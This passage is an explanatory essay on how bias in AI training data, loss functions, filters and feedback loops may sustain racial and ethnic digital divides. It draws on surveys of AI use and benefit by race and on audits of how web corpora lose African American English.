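# Self-reinforcing bias in AI training data and development, and the persistence of racial and ethnic digital divides

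## The digital divide and the argument under examination

The digital divide is a lasting difference between groups in their access to digital technology, their skill in using it, or what they gain from it. In the United States, federal measurements have shown racial and ethnic gaps since they began in the 1990s. As artificial intelligence (AI) has spread, some researchers have come to suspect that it can perpetuate the divide. AI systems learn from data that some groups supply in abundance and others hardly at all. The systems then work less well for the groups that supply little data, and people who are poorly served have less influence on later systems.

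Researchers distinguish three levels of the divide, the first of which is access. At the end of 1998, 29.8% of White households in the United States had the internet at home, compared with 12.6% of Hispanic and 11.2% of Black households. Asian and Pacific Islander households had the highest rate, at 36.0%. These figures come from *Household Access*, a chapter of a 1999 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Income accounted for only part of the difference. Among two-parent households earning under $35,000, White families were nearly three times as likely as Black families to be online.

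The second level concerns skill and use. Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, gave search tasks to a random sample of internet users in a suburban US county. All had access, but they differed widely in whether they found what they were looking for and how long it took. Hargittai argued that as more people went online, researchers would learn less and less about inequality by simply counting who was online. The third level is what people get out of the technology. In a representative sample of the Dutch population, van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, found that people of higher social status achieved more through the internet in several important areas of life, and that time spent online did not explain the difference.

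In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) apply the same three levels to ChatGPT, calling them access, capability and outcome. Unlike a telephone line, which works about equally well whoever is speaking, an AI system may interpret one person's words correctly and another's incorrectly. The web was already unequal in this way to some extent. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), Daepp and Slaughter cite early studies of Egypt, where a lack of material in people's own language limited what they could do online. In the 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot that they analysed from 2024, English was heavily over-represented in Asian and African countries, and the languages that models handled badly were especially scarce.

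### How developers make a model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has no knowledge of any language before training. Developers first gather a training corpus, the collection of text, speech or images from which the model will learn. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) lists textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites among the sources for language models. The raw collection also contains a great deal of spam, duplication and abuse, so developers use filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that select the documents to keep.

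Training comes next. The model guesses the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. The training program measures how wrong the guess was (the loss) and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the loss smaller, over and over. Developers normally aim for the lowest mean loss over all examples, a method known as average-loss training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, write out what this implies when the examples come from two groups:

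average loss = (share of A × loss on A) + (share of B × loss on B)

Suppose group B supplies 5% of the examples and group A the rest. Halving the loss on B from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers the average loss by 0.010. Reducing the loss on A from 0.10 to 0.08 lowers it by 0.019, so a training program that can make only one of these improvements will reduce the loss on A, even though that improvement is smaller. If the model can make both improvements, the conflict disappears, but its performance on B still suffers because it has few examples from B to learn from. In the science tests that Wang and colleagues studied, high-scoring answers by English language learners made up less than 1% of all answers.

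After this first training, a model can continue a text but answers questions poorly. Developers therefore show human raters pairs of answers and ask which is better, and the raters' choices are the preference data. Because raters are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score answers instead. They then adjust the main model towards answers that score well.

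Then the developers test the model and release it. People's conversations with it, their ratings and complaints, and the text they publish with its help can all become material for the next version. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) calls the process "naturally cyclic", because models influence decisions that change the world from which developers later collect data.

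### Needs, norms and power

The argument starts from three ways in which groups can differ on average. None of these differences holds for every member of a group.

Needs are what people require a technology to do for them. For example, a patient may need a model to warn her about a condition that doctors seldom record in people like her. Suresh and Guttag point out that medical data on a condition may exist only for patients judged ill enough for further screening. If doctors refer one group for screening less often, a model trained on those records will represent the condition as rare in that group and will not alert patients who need a warning.

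Norms are shared standards of speech and conduct. In African American English, the rule-governed variety of English that many, though not all, Black Americans speak, "she be working late" means that she usually works late. A grammar checker designed around mainstream American English, the variety used in US schools and most edited writing, marks the sentence as an error. Software that grades schoolwork can have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that scoring models tended to give English learners too low a mark when they knew the science but worded it differently from their classmates. English learners are defined by language, not race, but in both cases the software penalizes wording that differs from the norm.

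Power is the ability to decide what gets built, which data it uses, and how its success is judged. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that "correct" for bias by censoring parts of Black history. A community may object to such a correction and still have no say in it, because the developer chooses which complaint to address and how. Smith and colleagues also compared 91 research papers with 28 articles and reports for the general public. The public writing traced the harms to history and institutions, while the research mostly traced them no further than the dataset and so left out who had assembled it and for what purpose.

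### The argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Racial and ethnic groups differ in needs, norms and power.
2. These differences enter the data from which AI systems learn.
3. They also enter the choices that developers make.
4. As a result, the systems are less useful to some groups.
5. Lower usefulness shapes the next round of data and choices.
6. Nothing else offsets the effect.

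Conclusion: without deliberate intervention, the divide persists.

Premises 2 and 3 describe encoding, in which a difference between groups becomes a property of a dataset, a rating, a design choice or a trained model. Data and choices need separate premises because they require different fixes, as an example in Suresh and Guttag's paper shows. An engineer finds that a smile detector fails more often on women and reduces the problem by adding pictures of women. A colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates women lower, but it doesn't help. The fault there is the choice of what to predict: the model learns to predict human ratings of job candidates, which are themselves biased, so adding more ratings repeats the bias.

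Premise 4 needs evidence about usefulness itself. Evidence that bias is encoded is not enough, because a system can still be very useful to the people it is skewed against. Ma and colleagues estimated that nonwhite users gained more from each use of ChatGPT than white users did. They inferred the gain from people's browsing, which shows what people chose to use but not how good the answers were.

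Premise 5 turns the causal chain into a feedback loop. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a paper about errors in human reasoning rather than race, describes how biased outputs shape people's decisions and how the results return as text and feedback for training the next model. The paper also claims that each generation of models is more distorted than the last. The argument here does not need this stronger claim, since a self-reinforcing gap may still level off.

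Premise 6 is the easiest to challenge, because a single strong offsetting force would defeat it. Falling prices might be such a force. The summary of NTIA's 1999 report *Falling Through the Net* suggested that cheaper computers and internet service might continue to narrow the divide, but it still called for public policy until every home could afford them. The premise also depends on what counts as deliberate intervention. If every improvement that happens to help a badly served group counts, the conclusion can never be false. The conclusion is a definite claim only if deliberate intervention means action taken to close the gap. Few historical cases clearly test whether gaps persist without such action. The difference in telephone ownership between White and Black households fell from 10.6 to 7.9 percentage points between 1994 and 1998, but the government had policies to spread telephone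 service at the time.

### Two kinds of bias and two kinds of gap

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish four things, which an invented example can separate. In the example, a hospital chain builds an app that advises people whether to come in for a test for a condition. The condition affects 30 of every 100 people in both group A and group B. Doctors have tested group B less, however, so the old records show the condition in 30 of every 100 people from A and only 20 of every 100 from B, a gap in the data of 10 percentage points.

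- Inherited bias: the app recommends the test to 30 in 100 from A and 20 in 100 from B. Its skew matches the skew in the records.
- Amplified bias: the app recommends the test to 30 in 100 from A and 14 in 100 from B. The gap is now 16 points, 6 more than in the records.
- Persistent gap: every year the chain retrains the app on new records from clinics where nobody uses it. Doctors there go on testing group B less, and the gap is 10 points in the first year and 10 points in the tenth.
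- Self-reinforcing gap: the chain retrains the app on the records of its own users. People who followed its advice to stay at home had no test, so their illness never reached the records, and next year's app recommends the test to fewer people from B. The gap might go from 10 points to 15 to 17 and stay there, or it might keep growing.

The two kinds of bias describe how a model compares with its data at one moment, while the two kinds of gap describe what happens over time. Either kind of bias can occur with either kind of gap. An app that accurately reproduces the patterns in its records can still be part of a feedback loop, and an app that exaggerates those patterns may do so by the same amount every year.

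Amplification is well documented. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label who was doing what in photographs. Women were the cooks in about 66% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the model's labels for new pictures. The effect appeared for only 45.75% of the activities they examined. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that a shallow image generator trained on a collection of portraits, 58.32% of them of women, produced women in nearly that proportion, while deeper generators, which have more stages of processing, produced a higher proportion. A shallow generator with about as many adjustable numbers as the deep one behaved much like the small shallow one, which suggests that depth, not size, is the cause. Both studies concern gender, so they show that amplification can happen, but their figures do not carry over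 to race.

Wang and colleagues measure amplification as in the example, by subtracting the gap in the data from the gap in the model's output. They show that it arises from two kinds of error. Members of the larger group more often get high scores they do not deserve, and members of the smaller group more often fail to get high scores they deserve.

A gap's persistence does not show which of the two kinds it is. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, borrow a distinction from engineering. In a closed loop, a system's output becomes part of its input; in an open loop, it does not. Even a regularly retrained system is in an open loop if it would have received the same new examples whatever it had decided. The hospital's persistent gap is the open kind, because its cause is the doctors' continuing habits, not the app. Withdrawing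 the app would not change the records, so the remedy is to change how doctors order tests. A self-reinforcing gap can outlast its original cause. Changing the doctors' habits might not be enough to close it, because people whom the app has told to stay at home never reach a doctor.

Loops can also run through people's beliefs without changing the training data. Ma and colleagues describe a "belief trap", in which someone underrates ChatGPT, stops using it, and so never has the experience that would correct the impression. Pagan and colleagues found that loops can preserve, strengthen or reduce a bias, and that the loops in their simulations often settled at a stable level.

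Even a widening gap is weak evidence of a loop. Between 1997 and 1998, the gap in home internet access between White and Black households grew from 13.5 to 18.6 percentage points. Access grew faster among Black households (45.4%) than among White households (40.5%), but the gap still widened in percentage points because Black households started from a much lower level. If access had grown by 40.5% in both groups, the gap would have reached about 19 points without any feedback.

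## Who uses AI, and who gains from it, by race and ethnicity

In the 1990s, White households in the United States were far more likely than Black or Hispanic households to have internet access. AI chatbot use does not simply repeat that pattern. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of Black adults, 49% of Hispanic adults, 46% of White adults and 70% of Asian adults did.

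| Share of US adults who use chatbots | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At all | 46% | 49% | 49% | 70% |
| Daily | 20% | 26% | 24% | 47% |
| For tasks at work (employed adults only) | 36% | 37% | 36% | 60% |
| To get medical advice | 18% | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| To get news | 10% | 17% | 18% | 29% |

The figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers, so they may not hold for Asian Americans who speak little English. Asian adults' lead remained after Pew accounted for gender, age, income and education. Employed White, Black and Hispanic adults were almost equally likely to use chatbots at work.

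Among teenagers, some of the differences favour Black and Hispanic users. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers and their parents in the autumn of 2025 and found that 54% of the teenagers had used AI to help with schoolwork (Angelo, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, 2026). Black and Hispanic teenagers were more likely to find chatbots useful for schoolwork and to do much of it with their help (Pew Research Center, *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, 2026). Among Black teenagers, 37% said they were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with 26% of Hispanic and 23% of White teenagers.

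Jobs for the Future (JFF), a US employment and training organization, found still more enthusiasm among Black adults. Its November 2024 survey had 2,754 respondents aged 16 and over, and JFF recruited extra Black participants so that it could study them separately. In JFF's *Unlocking the Promise of AI for Black Learners and Workers* (2025), 53% of the 529 Black respondents used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 39% of all respondents, and 18% paid for the tools they used, compared with 10%. The overall figures include the Black respondents, so the gap between them and everyone else must have been somewhat larger than these percentages suggest. The figures do not give a direct comparison with White people.

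These surveys show no simple gap in use that puts Black or Hispanic people behind White people, but Census Bureau data do. In June 2025 the bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 78.3% of Asian, 57.3% of White, 50.3% of Hispanic and 46.6% of Black respondents said yes. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists*, analysed individual answers to the same survey. They also found White respondents ahead of Black and Hispanic respondents, but they put Black respondents (52.2%) ahead of Hispanic respondents (45.2%). The two analyses may have defined the groups differently.

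The Census Bureau and Pew asked different questions eight months apart. If someone never uses a chatbot but their daughter uses one for homework, the Census Bureau counts that person as a yes and Pew counts them as a no. The Census question also covered AI built into other products. Pew's question about personal use is more relevant to the feedback argument, because a system learns from the people who talk to it. Still, the Census figures are a reason to treat the matter as unsettled.

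Groups that use AI at equal rates can also differ in their reasons for not using it. Ford and Ford found that Black and Hispanic non-users were each about 10 percentage points less likely than White non-users to have actively opted out, after adjustment for age, income, education and other factors, although the difference for Black non-users was only marginally significant. More of the Black and Hispanic non-users had simply not taken up AI. Some of them may lack a reason to use it, and others may lack the means.

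### Gains by race

If racial and ethnic groups use AI at roughly equal rates, any divide must be in what they gain from it. There is much less evidence about gains than about use. Researchers have mostly asked people whether AI helps them, and have reported the answers by education and income more often than by race.

The polling company Gallup and its partners surveyed more than 17,000 workers for *The American Job Quality Study* (2026). They defined a quality job as one with fair pay, a safe and respectful workplace, room to advance, a voice in decisions and a sustainable schedule. Of employees who used AI at least weekly, 52% had such a job, compared with 32% of those who never used it. This difference does not show that AI improves jobs, since Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, describes AI users as more likely to hold quality jobs already. The EduLedger reported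 that the 2025 edition of the study found particular disadvantages in job quality for workers of color. This is some reason to expect them to gain less from AI even if they use it equally, since a worker with little say over her schedule may be unable to use an hour saved for anything she values. But Gallup's overview of the 2026 study does not break down the benefits of AI by race, so this remains untested.

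Hours saved are a more direct measure of benefit. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) asked 20,275 US workers how much time AI saved them. A third used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the time saved. The share saving at least an hour a week was 59% among workers with a graduate degree and 20% among those with only a high school diploma.

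Most of that difference comes from use. Lazer and colleagues found that 74% of workers with graduate degrees used AI for work at least monthly, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Dividing the share of workers who saved time by the share who used AI shows that about 80% of users with graduate degrees saved time, compared with about 67% of users with high school diplomas. If high school graduates had used AI at the same rate as workers with graduate degrees, but the same 67% of users had saved time, 49% of all high school graduates would have done so. Use therefore accounts for about 29 points of the 39-point gap, and lower benefit among users accounts for the other 10. The same calculation for Black and White workers would separate a second-level divide, in use, from a third-level divide, in benefit. The report by Lazer and colleagues includes a breakdown by race and ethnicity, but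 its key findings concern education, income, sex, age, training and industry. Its sample was not random, and the workers estimated the hours themselves.

The Census Bureau asked a similar question in March 2026. Among workers who had used AI in the previous week, 31% said it had saved them one to two hours, and 15% said more than four (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). The article breaks down AI use by education, sex and age, but not by race, and reports hours saved only for workers as a whole.

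In JFF's survey, 36% of Black respondents had used AI to try to get a better job, almost twice the share in the whole sample, and 21% said it had led to a significant improvement in their careers. These figures are encouraging, but a person who got a better job with an AI-written résumé may have got it anyway. Ma and colleagues' estimate of larger gains for nonwhite ChatGPT users also suggests a benefit, though it too is indirect.

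None of these surveys measures how AI affected pay, learning or health in each racial group. Pew's figures on medical advice show who asked a chatbot, but not whether the advice was right or whether anyone got better. For schoolwork, heavy use might even be a bad sign. Ford and Ford point out that students who have AI complete their assignments may learn less and fall further behind over time. The Gallup study could partly fill this gap for pay and working conditions, because more than 11,000 workers answered in both years. Researchers could compare workers of each race who began using AI between the two surveys with similar workers who did not.

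Until someone does this, people's expectations are a weak substitute because they conflict. In a poll of workers by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, described in *AI at Work* (2026), 12% of Black workers thought AI would replace their job, compared with 4% of White workers. Ford and Ford, however, found that Black AI users were 13 points less likely than otherwise similar White users to worry about its effect on their careers. These results may both be correct, since the poll covered workers in general and Ford and Ford's figure covers only people in households that used AI. Gioino (2026), in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, reports a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey of who will have to change careers by 2035, but like the expectations, this forecast does not measure present gains.

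### Race or class

Many of the differences described so far follow education and income more closely than race. In June 2025 Census data reported by USAFacts, 40.2% of households with incomes under $25,000 used AI, compared with 76.7% of those with incomes of $150,000 or more. Use was 46.1% among people whose education ended with high school and 74.9% among those with a bachelor's degree. Black and Hispanic Americans have lower incomes on average and fewer degrees, so differences in income and education could explain some or all of a racial gap in use.

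Daepp and Counts (2024), in *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States*, used Bing searches from December 2022 to May 2023, the first six months after ChatGPT's release, to calculate the share of searches in each of 2,397 counties that were for ChatGPT. They then compared counties within the same state. When their model included only racial makeup, a county whose Asian share of the population was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had 1.28 times the rate of ChatGPT searches. When they added education, the ratio fell to 1.06. In the full model, which also included income, employment and industry, it was 1.08, while the ratio for the share of college graduates was 1.43, the largest of any factor.

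The ratio for the Black share of the population was close to 1 in all of these models, meaning that it made almost no difference, but two other results make this finding less secure. When Daepp and Counts repeated the analysis with Google searches in 198 metropolitan areas, a higher Black share was associated with fewer searches, at a ratio of 0.92, even after adjustment for education and the other variables. In the Bing data, the negative association was also present until they adjusted for each county's state. Searches were rarest in a group of states that included Louisiana, Alabama and Mississippi, where Black residents make up a large part of the population. All of these results describe places, so they do not show which residents were searching.

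In Ford and Ford's individual-level data, Black respondents were 4.9 percentage points less likely than White respondents to live in a household that used AI, and Hispanic respondents were 11.9 points less likely. After adjustment for age, income, education and other factors, the gaps shrank to 2.1 and 4.2 points. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, though real gaps may remain. The test statistic reported for Black respondents implies a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the data are compatible with a considerable Black-White gap in either direction.

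The income gap in teenagers' AI use may be growing. RAND, a US research organization, surveyed about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) reports that parents with higher incomes use AI more and give their teenagers more encouragement to use it. According to CRPE, an education research center, the gap in use between teenagers from high-income and low-income families doubled from 12 percentage points in 2024 to 24 in 2025. But those figures came from parents, and Angelo notes that many parents don't know their children use AI for schoolwork. Parents who use AI themselves may simply know more about their children's use. When Pew asked teenagers directly, about 20% of those in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. Richer teenagers may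 be more likely to use AI at all, while poorer teenagers who use it may rely on it more heavily.

Whether class matters much more than race depends on why education differs between groups. In an invented example, 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates use AI, whatever their race. Graduates make up 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

- Use in group A: (0.40 × 70%) + (0.60 × 40%) = 52%
- Use in group B: (0.20 × 70%) + (0.80 × 40%) = 46%

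The gap is 6 points. It disappears if a researcher adjusts for education by comparing graduates with graduates and non-graduates with non-graduates. The cause of the difference in graduation rates doesn't affect this calculation, but it does affect how to interpret the result.

Adjusting for education can remove a misleading link between race and AI use, but it can also hide a real one. A county with a large university and many technology firms attracts educated people of every race, including many Asian Americans. Its residents would search for ChatGPT often even if Asian and White residents behaved identically, so a researcher who ignored education would wrongly attribute those searches to the county's racial makeup. But if group B has fewer graduates because racial segregation put its children in worse-funded schools, then race affected AI use through education, and adjusting for education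 removes that effect from the result. Diya Wynn, who leads work on responsible AI at Amazon Web Services, described part of this process when she told JFF that funding schools through property taxes can be a serious barrier to opportunity. Adjusting for state, as Daepp and Counts did, carries the same risk, because a state's history of racial policy may be one reason its residents are poorer or less educated.

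An adjusted gap therefore shows only whether people of different races but the same education use AI at different rates. This helps in choosing a remedy, because if the adjusted gap is near zero, better schools would probably do more for equal use than promoting chatbots in Black neighbourhoods. But a near-zero adjusted gap does not show that the original gap had nothing to do with race. Class does not explain every difference either, since the Asian lead in Pew's data remained after adjustment for both income and education.

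### Equal use with unequal errors

Adjusting for class also doesn't account for a tool that works less well for one group. Several commercial speech recognition systems, for example, have made more errors with Black speakers than with White speakers. Two clerks with the same education, salary and software might each dictate 1,000 words a day, which saves each of them 20 minutes of typing before corrections. If the software gets 50 of the first clerk's words wrong and 150 of the second's, and each correction takes six seconds, the first clerk spends 5 minutes on corrections and the second spends 15. After corrections, the first clerk saves 15 minutes a day and the second saves 5.

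Pew's questions would classify both clerks as daily users who use AI at work. A log of minutes spent with the software might even make the second clerk look more enthusiastic. The clerks have equal access, and the second does not lack skill, but they differ in what they gain, which is the third level of the digital divide. Because the fault is in the software, a training course would be the wrong remedy.

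How much a person gains from an AI tool depends on what they would have done without it as well as on how accurate it is, so a group that gets worse answers can still gain more. A student with no tutor may gain more from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong than a student with a good tutor gains from one that is nearly always right. This could be why Ma and colleagues' estimate favoured nonwhite users, even if those users got worse answers. To find out, researchers would have to measure both the errors each group encounters and the alternatives each group has.

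## How minority speech is lost or distorted in training text

African American English is a good test of premise 2, that differences between groups enter the data, because researchers have studied the dialect in several training corpora. A corpus may contain too little of the dialect or a distorted version of it, such as an advertiser's imitation. Collecting more text would ease a shortage but could add to the distortion.

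A minority dialect's share of training text can shrink when people write online, when a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) collects their pages, and when filters sort those pages.

### Who writes online, and what crawlers collect

Black and White Americans now use chatbots at similar rates in Pew's surveys, but they contribute very unequally to some of the texts that developers value most. Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023) reports that Black people made up 11.6% of the US population but only 1.1% of US Wikipedia editors. Its *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) still described the ethnic gap among editors as pronounced. Racial minorities are also underrepresented in journalism and book publishing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures showing that racial minorities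 made up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff, and that Black people held about 5% of jobs in book publishing.

More diverse authors would not necessarily add much dialect, because Wikipedia editors and reporters of every race usually write in mainstream American English. African American English is most natural in conversation, and little conversation reaches the web as text. In *Data Caricatures*, a study of the dialect in training corpora, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) note that transcripts of natural speech are not widely available online. Much of the dialect is therefore missing before developers make any decisions about training data.

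Most large open corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined one of these, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which contains 365 million documents from the April 2019 crawl. Google's patent search supplied more text than any other website, and Wikipedia and large newspapers also ranked high. Personal writing is a minority of the web more generally. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creators and found that about three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations.

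Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of the African American English documents in C4 to a list of about 99,000 popular websites. Most of the matched documents came from entertainment sites, including song lyrics pages, and many others came from technology sites such as social media and forums.

### How researchers identify the dialect

Researchers use a classifier to identify dialect because nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built the usual one in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, using tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates the probability of each of four labels for a text: African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned and other English. Deas and colleagues counted a document as African American English if that label was the most probable.

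Three native speakers of the dialect, all trained in linguistics, then checked the classifier by reading 1,054 texts it had picked out of C4.

| Probability of African American English, according to the classifier | Texts in which annotators found dialect features |
| --- | --- |
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

The classifier was wrong more often than right in every probability range, and most often in the highest. Many of the documents it mislabelled were lists of search terms and names of artists, such as Lil Wayne. These words are common in tweets by Black users, but a list of them has no grammar.

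The table also leaves out most of the documents labeled African American English. C4 has 280,604 of them, but the ranges in the table contain only about 60,000. In the rest, African American English was the most probable of the four labels but had a probability below 50%, and the annotators judged none of these documents.

The classifier must also miss some text by speakers of the dialect, because they don't always use its distinctive grammar. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, took 100 short passages from recorded interviews with speakers. They chose only interviews by African American interviewers who knew the speaker well, since people may shift towards mainstream English with strangers. A linguist looked for five grammatical features, including the "be" in "he be walking to school", and found none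 of them in 37 of the passages. Those 37 may contain other features of the dialect, but a method that depends on obvious markers would probably miss many of these passages. Counts of African American English in training text are therefore rough estimates, with errors in both directions.

### What filters remove

Filters discard most of what crawlers collect. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several common filters to a sample of Common Crawl. A filter for English left 28.2% of the text, and the full set of filters used to build DCLM-Baseline, a well-known corpus, left 2.1%. When filters keep so little, a modest difference in how they treat two kinds of text can greatly change the proportions of each in what remains.

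The simplest filters are fixed rules. C4's developers dropped documents with fewer than five sentences, and the rules in *FineWeb2* (2025) require at least 50 words. These rules are not based on dialect, but they exclude short, informal posts. The African American English tweets that Deas and colleagues used in their tests averaged about 20 words or word pieces, so a typical one would fail the 50-word rule if it stood alone on a page.

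C4's developers also removed every document that contained any word on a block list of "bad" words, which was originally made to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the block list and found that the filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the removed documents belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

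Part of this gap may come from Dodge and colleagues' use of the same tweet-based classifier to measure dialect. The block list contains a racial slur in the spelling that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. If that word also makes the classifier more likely to label a document African American English, the labeled documents will contain blocked words more often than other writing in the dialect.

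The block list also explains only part of the scarcity. Deas and colleagues put the share of African American English at 0.07% of C4's documents with the block list and 0.11% without it, an increase of more than half that still leaves the dialect very rare.

Word lists also remove text about minority groups, whatever dialect it is in. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters, including C4's list of sexual vocabulary, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 99.3% and a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1%. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, though this is not the filters' general error rate, because the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed. One sentence they would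 have kept described the hostile reception of a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s.

Toxicity classifiers learn from people's ratings of offensive comments, so they can pick up the raters' reactions to dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) describes the classifiers' bias as well documented. Language filters estimate the probability that a document is in English, and C4's developers required at least 99%. Lucy and colleagues found that one language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed a looser test for English. Some pages scored lower because of unfamiliar names, and others mixed English with another language. Such filters could also remove bilingual writing by Hispanic Americans.

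### How a quality filter works

A quality filter is usually a classifier that compares each document with writing its developers consider good. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the one that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They gave a training program two piles of text. One pile came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the other was a random sample of Common Crawl. The program then assigned a weight to each word and pair of words, according to how well it distinguished the piles. The filter scores a new document by adding up the weights:

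log-odds of "high quality" = constant + sum of (weight × number of occurrences)

Words typical of the reference pile tend to have positive weights, and those typical of the random pile negative ones. In an invented example, a restaurant review in mainstream English has log-odds of 0, a 50% probability of being "high quality". The same review in African American English contains two word pairs that are rare in Wikipedia and newspapers, each with a weight of −0.7, which lower its log-odds to −1.4, a probability of about 20%. A filter that keeps documents above 40% would discard the African American English version, even though it gives the same information about the restaurant.

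A high score therefore means that a document resembles the reference sources, not that it is accurate or well written. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between reliable and unreliable news sites. Essays from an English exam scored 0.74 on average when the question was about advertising and 0.05 when it was about group travel, and the question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those using "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 percentage points lower.

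Claims that quality filters disadvantage some social groups often build on the same study, but its evidence on race is weak. Gururangan and colleagues scored school newspaper articles from 968 US high schools and found higher scores in urban areas and in places with more graduates and more expensive homes. Each effect was modest. For example, a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees was associated with a 1-point increase in the score. When they added each school's racial makeup to the analysis, the share of Black students had no significant effect, while a higher share of Asian students was associated with higher scores. This does not show that the filter treats African American English fairly, since school newspaper articles are probably mostly in mainstream English regardless of who writes them.

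Deas and colleagues tested dialect more directly by running 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered collection. The filters included language, toxicity and quality classifiers, and language models prompted to rate text. Half of the documents were at least 80% likely to be African American English, and the other half were at least 80% likely to be White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave lower scores to the African American English documents.

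This result calls for some caution, because the annotators had found dialect features in fewer than a third of the C4 documents with such high probabilities. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the low-scoring documents were keyword lists, which a good filter should remove. The same problem may explain why two filters trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's were exceptions, giving *higher* scores to the African American English documents although Wikipedia contains hardly any of the dialect. Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters act partly as topic filters, and that one based on Wikipedia gave high scores to websites about music. A page full of rappers' names might therefore score well because of its topic.

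In a second test, Deas and colleagues used interview transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the lyrics or tweets. Since transcripts are rare online, the researchers concluded that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than the filters do. The test included no transcripts, lyrics or tweets in mainstream English for comparison, so it could not show how much of a low score was due to dialect rather than the type of text. A better experiment would compare how many posts a filter keeps in each dialect, using the same posts translated by native speakers.

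### How small losses multiply

Developers usually apply several filters in a row, but most audits, including that of Lucy and colleagues, test them one at a time. Losses can add up across filters. In a hypothetical crawl of 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 (0.1%) are in dialect. If each of three filters keeps 90% of the mainstream documents that reach it and 70% of the dialect documents, 343 dialect documents remain, and they make up about 0.05% of the filtered set.

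- Mainstream: 999,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 728,300 documents
- Dialect: 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 343 documents

The dialect's share falls from 0.1% to 0.047%, or 47% of its original level, although no single filter removes a third of the dialect documents. The example assumes that each filter removes 30% of the dialect documents that reach it. If all three flagged exactly the same documents, the second and third would remove nothing more, and the share would fall only to about 78% of its original level. Real filters probably overlap partly, because a post with swear words, short sentences and unusual spelling can fail several tests at once.

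Developers may eventually find that filtering less improves their models. Mohri and colleagues trained models on the same small sample of the web with and without filters. With enough computing power, the larger models did best on the unfiltered text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the opposite for German, where several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection worked better than one pass over a larger, looser one. The results may be compatible, since Mohri and colleagues found an advantage only after models had gone through the unfiltered text many times. Neither study measured performance on a minority dialect. Developers still use quality filters, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method in which an existing language model judges each document against a written definition of quality.

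### What remains in the corpora

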